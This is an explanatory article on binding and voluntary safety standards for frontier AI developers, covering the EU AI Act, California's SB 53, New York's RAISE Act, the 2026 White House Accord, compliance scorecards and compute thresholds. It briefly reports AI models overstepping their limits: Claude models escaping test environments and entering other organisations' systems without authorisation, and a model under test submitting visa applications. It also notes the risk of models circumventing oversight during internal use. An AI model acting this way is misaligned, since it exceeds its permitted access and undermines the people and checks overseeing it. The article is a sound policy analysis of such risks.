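# Binding ethical and security standards for large AI projects

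## What makes a standard for AI developers binding

Binding standards for large AI projects are legal rules about how organisations build, guard, use and release the most capable AI models. A large AI project trains or runs such models, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, using computing power that few organisations can afford. One training run at the size where the EU's strictest duties begin costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and only a handful of companies worked at that level at the time.

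The companies and public bodies that train large AI models ("developers") have mostly written their own rules. The legal scholar Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have contributed mainly ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules in its AI Act of 2024. California and New York have since passed their own laws. As of December 2026, the US federal government relied on promises that six companies signed at the White House. Rules can be hard to distinguish from promises because some legal duties carry no penalty and some promises are enforceable.

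### From training run to release

A project starts with a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months passing text, images and computer code through a model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so the developer has to test it to find out what it can do. These tests, or evaluations, can go wrong. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A rule that deals only with what customers do with a model would not cover incidents that happen during the developer's own tests.

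The trained weights are stored as files on the developer's servers. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. Theft therefore undoes most other safeguards at once, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Developers also use models internally, often before releasing them. A model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer may have access to sensitive company systems, perhaps including those that monitor it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, singles out the danger of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during such internal use.

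The last stage is release, or deployment. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model once it lets outsiders use it, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. That covers both paid access through the developer's servers, which the developer can cut off, and publication of the weights, which nobody can reverse. The main worry at this stage is misuse, such as a user getting expert-level help with a biological weapon.

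SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage, use and deployment, but some of the law's duties depend on whether a developer releases a model or uses it internally. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it releases the model, but not if it keeps the model in-house. For internal use, a large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk, by default every three months.

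### Five parts of a binding standard

A binding standard has five parts:

- an addressee, the named person or class of organisations that must act;
- a duty specific enough for an outsider to check;
- evidence that the addressee must produce or keep;
- an overseer with the power to obtain that evidence and act on it;
- a consequence for breach.

The promise "outside auditors will check the safety controls of advanced AI" does not specify which developers it covers, so each can assume it applies to others. It also does not define the audit, so an afternoon of interviews could count as one. If auditors need not leave a record, nobody can tell a thorough check from a lenient one, and a record is of little use if no authority can demand to see it. Even with all of these requirements in place, a developer could ignore findings it dislikes if doing so had no consequences.

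The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises made in September 2026. Its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It is clear who made this promise, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies' minimum standards for the controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. The accord also created no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

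Even a statute can impose a duty on some developers without penalizing them for ignoring it. Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, which each law defines by its own threshold) must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. However, the penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer", one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller developer that fails to report faces no civil penalty under the act. New York's lawmakers copied this arrangement. The gap may be narrow in practice, since few small companies can pay for training on this scale, but a start-up with rich investors can do so before it has much revenue.

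Promises without legal force can also constrain AI developers, because customers, investors and journalists can punish a breach. Such promises can take effect faster than laws. New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025 and it takes effect in January 2027, while the Accord's first deadlines came about three months after it was signed. However, outsiders can punish a breach only if they learn of it, and a promise that requires no evidence of compliance gives them no reliable way to find out.

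### Disclosure, process, outcome and permission

Rules also differ in what they demand, whatever their legal force.

Disclosure rules require a developer to share certain information. Under SB 53, a release report must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Officials can easily check compliance with such rules, which leave engineering decisions to the developer. But a developer can comply fully while disclosing something alarming, or while disclosing very little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* leaves open whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

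Process rules prescribe steps that developers must take. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, to assess and mitigate those risks. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing which risks they test for and how they will address them. With process rules, lawmakers don't need to know in advance which tests or safeguards work, and the answer may change within a year. But a developer can complete every step and still release a dangerous model. SB 53 also lets each developer set its own thresholds, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less.

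Outcome rules specify a result and leave the method open. Article 55 contains one, which requires the developer to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. After a theft, a completed checklist would not by itself show that protection was adequate. But somebody has to decide what "adequate" means, and several of the gravest risks have no agreed measure. No engineer can certify the probability that a model will escape its developer's control the way a bridge engineer certifies a load. A New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would move part of the way from process rules towards outcome rules. It would have the state's regulator write minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028, so developers would no longer be the only ones setting the standards they must meet.

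Prior permission means that a developer needs a licence before it trains, uses or releases a model, whereas other kinds of rule let it proceed unless someone stops it. This gives an authority its best chance to act before any harm occurs, but it causes delay and requires officials who understand the model well enough to refuse. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act includes a weak form of this requirement. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must list names, addresses, owners and contact persons, which makes the requirement closer to company registration than to drug approval.

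Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for assessment before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Such testing amounts to a system of permission only if the tester can also block a release.

California deliberately chose to regulate through disclosure and process. The Legislature said it intended to "create more transparency", and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. Brookings describes this as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology's development. The objection is that the evidence may arrive after the harm, and SB 53 concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The disagreement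 depends largely on whether small failures come before large ones. If they do, lawmakers will learn from incident reports what to require. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are some evidence for that view, because developers disclosed them and a commitment against unintended hacking appeared in the Accord soon afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, since the first serious misuse could itself be catastrophic.

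### How a voluntary document becomes binding

A legislature can attach a penalty to a promise that companies already make. Before SB 53, the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, as the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings, though it added that not all developers reported consistently. The statute now makes a large developer liable for failing to comply with its own framework. The developer can still change what that duty requires by rewriting the framework, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

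Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal guidance document for incident reporting if its standards are about as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules. After that, failing to meet the guidance violates California law, even if the guidance is not binding under federal law.

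The EU took a less direct approach. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is a voluntary text by independent experts on how to meet the AI Act's duties, which bind companies whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does not list Meta as a signatory. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the EU Code, which in practice makes the code the standard for judging whether they meet their duties under the Act.

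Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers who follow harmonised standards, the formal technical norms of European standards bodies, receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the Act. Until such standards exist, developers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is a weaker position. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the legal protection that signatories get by crediting the Code with this presumption. Under Article 56, the Commission may also approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", and it could write compulsory common rules itself if the code came too late or proved inadequate.

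Contracts can bind developers on a smaller scale. If a ministry or a bank writes a developer's safety framework into a purchase agreement, it can sue or end the agreement when the developer departs from the framework. Usually only the parties can enforce such a term, and the buyer may prefer a discount to a dispute. A contract can also weaken a public rule. SB 53, for example, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a developer.

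Under consumer-protection law, an authority can treat a company's claim about its safety practices as a deceptive practice if the claim misleads buyers, even if the company had no obligation to make it. SB 53 applies similar logic to catastrophic risk. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The law also leaves remedies under other laws intact. A ban on misleading claims alone favors companies that say little, so it works better alongside a duty to disclose, which makes silence a breach too.

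### The main instruments

A government can adopt a rule well before anyone can enforce it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises those models' developers, could enforce them only a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market when the duties began. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version three months later, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

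| Instrument | Main dates | Addressee | Overseer | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force 1 August 2024; enforceable for new models from 2 August 2026 | Developers ("providers") of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | AI Office | Binding |
| EU Code | Published 10 July 2025 | Developers that sign | AI Office | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
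| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on large ones | Office of Emergency Services for reports; Attorney General for penalties | Binding |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models built, released or run in New York, with most duties on large ones | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Enacted, not yet in force |
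| The Accord (US federal) | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | A committee of each company's own board | Voluntary |

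## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Large US developers had already made safety promises at the White House before the Accord. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments that they had negotiated with President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

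Officials presented the promises as a stopgap. The administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

### From the 2023 promises to safety frameworks

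Two of the eight commitments concerned safety before release: red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and sharing information about risks with other companies and governments. The two security commitments were to protect the weights of unreleased models and to offer rewards to outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. The other four covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

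The first seven companies applied these promises only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a new model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 was not covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version specified who would do the checking. When the first companies signed, the journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

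In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several continents agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk from a model, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. These promises were more specific than those of 2023 because they tied decisions about development and deployment to test results. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

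Anthropic had published such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections Anthropic would need at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level before the protections for that level were ready, the company would pause development and deployment. The policy also included procedural measures, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer.

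### How companies scored against their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest test of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise on societal risks into four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. They then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point wherever a document showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

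The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did better because the commitments fitted their businesses better, so the gap doesn't show that signing early made companies safer.

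Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores reported there average 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outside reports of vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only they showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models.

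The data are consistent with companies keeping the promises that help them sell and neglecting the expensive, less visible ones, but they also have more innocent explanations. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the eleven zeros also went to firms that hardly develop models, for which the commitment made little sense. Secrecy is only a partial defence, though, because at least one company had documented each of the three security indicators.

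Points can also overstate what companies do. A document can show that a company has a policy but not that staff follow it, and the researchers had no access to the companies' systems. They also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of sexual exploitation. The highest-scoring commitment, on labelling AI-made content, averaged 92% partly because companies with no audio or image models passed automatically. The average among the eight companies with such models was 84%.

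Scores based on public documents are good evidence of what companies disclose and weaker evidence of what they do. They provide almost no evidence of what the promises caused, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they did for each promise and especially what they changed.

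In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on what the experts consider good practice, whether or not a company promised it. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The scores run from 0 to 4.3, like American university grades. The table compares them with those in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

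| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
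| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Companies did worst in both editions on existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI systems that might match or surpass people and escape their control. The best grade in that area was a D+. Companies did better at sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-.

Seven of the eight companies graded in both editions scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The scores alone are weaker evidence for that than they seem. The three leaders' scores barely changed. OpenAI lost only three hundredths of a point, but this moved it across the 2.3 boundary from a C+ to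 a C. The institute also raised the number of indicators for current harms from seven to nine, so the two editions did not measure quite the same thing. The drops of about half a point each at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to rounding or the changed indicators.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Changes to the commitments themselves are more direct evidence of erosion. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest grade in both editions, removed its commitment to halt development if its models outran its safety measures.

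Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Firstpost reported that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

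Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a published roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports, external review of those reports, and commitments that depend on what competitors do. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the risk reports are due every three to six months.

The new duties are in one respect easier to check than the old one, because anyone can see whether a report appeared on time, whereas only Anthropic could say whether its protections were adequate for the next level of capability. But the old promise, if kept, would have stopped a training run, and Anthropic in effect replaced it with a requirement to disclose information.

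The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics argued that if Anthropic could not make such a commitment, nobody else had reason to. In the company's defence, it changed the policy openly and explained why, which is better than keeping a strict text and ignoring it. However, a board member described the earlier approach as tying the company "to the mast", which weakens that defence, because people tie themselves to a mast so that they cannot get loose when temptation comes. A promise to pause does not constrain a company until a pause is needed, which is also when the company has its strongest reason to revise the promise.

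Whether Anthropic's argument holds depends on what a lone pause would achieve. If rivals are close behind and careless, they would soon overtake the cautious developer, and the world would get the same models with weaker protections. If the cautious developer is well ahead, or if its pause would push governments and competitors to act, stopping alone could still reduce the risk. The dispute is partly about facts that nobody outside the leading companies can see, such as how far apart they are. But even on Anthropic's account, the difficulty is pausing alone, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all the companies at once. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input.

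Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May 2026, about one a month, each with a marked-up copy that lets outsiders see what changed. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but anyone who relies on the policy has to keep rereading it. SB 53 would allow a revision like February's as long as the company published and justified it.

Scores are a poor guide to such changes. Anthropic gave up the pause, the best-known promise in the field, and later that year the Future of Life Institute's panel raised the company's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B- in its next edition. The experts may have thought the roadmap and external review more than made up for the loss, or the indicators may give higher scores for thoroughness than for strictness.

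### The four layers of the Accord

Seven months after that revision, President Trump and six companies signed the Accord, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
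2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and listed companies use a similar arrangement, in which one group runs a control, a second tests it and a third supervises both. This is meant to stop a team from assessing its own work, but it does little if all three groups depend on a management that wants a favourable answer.

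The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a timetable after the companies met with its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan lists the five commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The scope of the audit and its finishing date |
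| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting has to take place |

The Accord does better on the addressee than on the other four parts of a binding standard, because the companies are few and their leaders signed in person. Elon Musk signed for xAI, though the December timetable names SpaceX. Coverage is narrower than in 2023, however, because Microsoft and Amazon signed then but are not among the six companies now.

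The duties vary in how easily an outsider could check them. An outsider could confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but "robust" internal controls could mean almost anything, and each company will write its own minimum standards for them. The commitment that models must not enter other systems in unintended ways is easier to test, because a single confirmed break-in would show that the controls had failed. None of the four layers expressly covers the theft of model weights, the area where companies had scored worst on the 2023 promises.

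Most of the evidence stays inside the company, because the auditor and the internal teams report to the board committee and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the reports or send them to the government. Wang and colleagues had identified the same flaw in the 2023 commitments, where companies made public promises but nobody created a mechanism to monitor them or inform the public. The December timetable adds events that journalists can follow, but it doesn't make the findings public.

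The main overseer is thus a committee of directors, who owe their duties to the company. The committee cannot be well informed unless the auditor is independent and competent, but the Accord does not define who may audit or what independence means, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements, but the omission is clear from the Accord's text.

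The government's task force could be a second overseer. It adopted a charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). An incident at Anthropic had already prompted its first "action"; according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). So officials do respond to particular failures, but the Accord gives them no right to inspect a company or demand an auditor's report.

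It also sets no penalty for breach. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted questions about enforcement before the text was public, and the timetable has not resolved them. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that buys AI and controls chip exports. That may deter companies, but it depends on the president's priorities, and a company cannot know the consequences of a breach in advance.

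### The case for promises and the case against

Supporters of voluntary rules see the Accord's looseness as useful because it lets companies try different methods and use one approach across countries with different legal systems. Companies can also focus on safety, whereas a statute might push them to minimise legal risk. Supporters also argue that developers know their models better than officials do and can change a test as soon as it stops working. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them at the September event. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the document in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation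 standard, but added that other questions remained unanswered.

Voluntary commitments can also serve as a trial run for legislation. Safety frameworks did so for SB 53 and, according to GovAI, also became a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies that had already published a framework could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. The Accord's signatories acknowledged that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...".

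A trial run, however, needs an end and results that someone can study. The 2023 commitments produced neither a public record of compliance nor the federal regulation they were supposed to precede. After the Accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. A promise can then take the place of a law, because politicians can point to it when someone asks what they have done. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

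Competition is the more basic objection. Even if two developers would both prefer a joint pause to no pause, each may still gain by continuing while the other stops, and each knows that the other has the same temptation. A promise doesn't change these incentives, but a large enough penalty for continuing does. Anthropic's revision fits this pattern closely, as does the company's own explanation for it. The pattern matters less for easy measures, such as publishing a list of a model's intended uses, which a company can take whatever its rivals do. That is some reason to leave easy measures to promises and use the law only for demanding ones, although a national law has the same weakness when the competitor is abroad.

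Whether binding rules work better in practice is still uncertain. In 2025 Wang and colleagues found little evidence to confirm the strengths or weaknesses of either approach, because most of the policies were so new. The finding that companies kept about half of their promises, as far as documents show, indicates that a signature alone is weak assurance, but it does not establish that they would have obeyed a statute more faithfully.

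Companies continue to make new pledges. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that in early December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that followed a meeting with King Charles III. That month, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Large companies can have selfish reasons to want regulation, since smaller rivals may find it harder to afford. But Microsoft had signed both the 2023 commitments and the new principles, and its proposal would put the decisive test outside the developer's control.

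## Which projects the rules cover

Most AI models are too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. A law that put the same duties on a university's translation model as on the model behind ChatGPT would burden thousands of developers to reach a handful. Rules for large AI projects therefore need a trigger, a test for which models and developers they cover.

A developer should be able to apply the test before training starts, or it will learn of its duties too late to meet some of them. The test should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. California's SB 53 lists all of these aims as points for the state's Department of Technology to weigh in a yearly review of the act's definitions.

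Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is simple and known early, because a developer has to plan and pay for it in advance. But it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Company size or spending is easier for outsiders to check, since it appears in company accounts, but a rule based on it could miss a small company training a dangerous model and cover a large one whose models are harmless. Measured capability, such as a model's results in tests of hacking or biology, is closest to the actual danger, but nobody can measure it until the developer has built at least part of the model, and tests can miss abilities. A regulator can also designate particular models, including ones that fixed criteria would miss, but developers cannot easily predict its decisions, and officials have to find out about a model first.

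The laws in the EU, California and New York all start from training compute and add other triggers to it.

### How to estimate training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the chips do about two operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The total is therefore approximately

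C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other designs use only some of their parameters at a time, so N can be much smaller than the model's full size.

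Training a model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's of 10^26. A model with five times as many parameters (N = 5 × 10^11) and twice as many tokens (D = 4 × 10^13) needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

A developer can also calculate its compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, H100 chips run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would cross the EU's threshold in a little over three weeks and California's in just under eight months.

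The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have passed 10^25 without knowing it.

The legal total is also broader than one training run. In the EU, it includes the operations used for fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller set of data) and for generating artificial training data, unless those data are public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests or failed experiments.

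### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The AI Act puts basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on developers of any general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission applies that label to models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The safety and security duties in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

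The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so a notification can arrive well before a finished model is available to test.

The developer may try to rebut the presumption when it submits the notification. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses risks that its developer must manage. The stricter duties remain in force during the review. If officials accept the developer's arguments, the duties end when the developer is told of the decision.

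The rules also cover models below the line if the Commission designates them, which it can do on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data among the factors, and the European Commission adds evaluations of capability, number of users and access to tools. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer.

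According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer cannot avoid the stricter duties by publishing such a model's weights.

### Compute and revenue in California and New York

SB 53 has no rebuttal or designation procedure. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so coverage can begin on the first day of training. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Counting affiliates prevents a high-revenue group from avoiding these duties by training its models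 in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 defined "large developer" by compute alone and let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare start-ups. The enacted version sets the threshold at $500 million, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. Changing California's threshold therefore takes a new law, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

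New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The act also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment replaced these tests with California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act exempts accredited universities in the state that do academic research, and the New York State Senate's text limits the act to nongovernmental developers.

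| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company test | None | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties |
| Way out for a model above the line | Rebuttal | None | Academic exemption only |
| Way in for a model below the line | Designation | None | None |
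| Models used only inside the company | Covered in some cases | Covered | Covered |

### Where training compute misleads

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more companies can cross it with models that are far from the best. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less compute, so a dangerous model may stay below it. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, told Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that many models had probably passed the EU's threshold. He added that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Raising the threshold would exclude more of the weaker models, but it would also miss more of the dangerous ones that need less compute.

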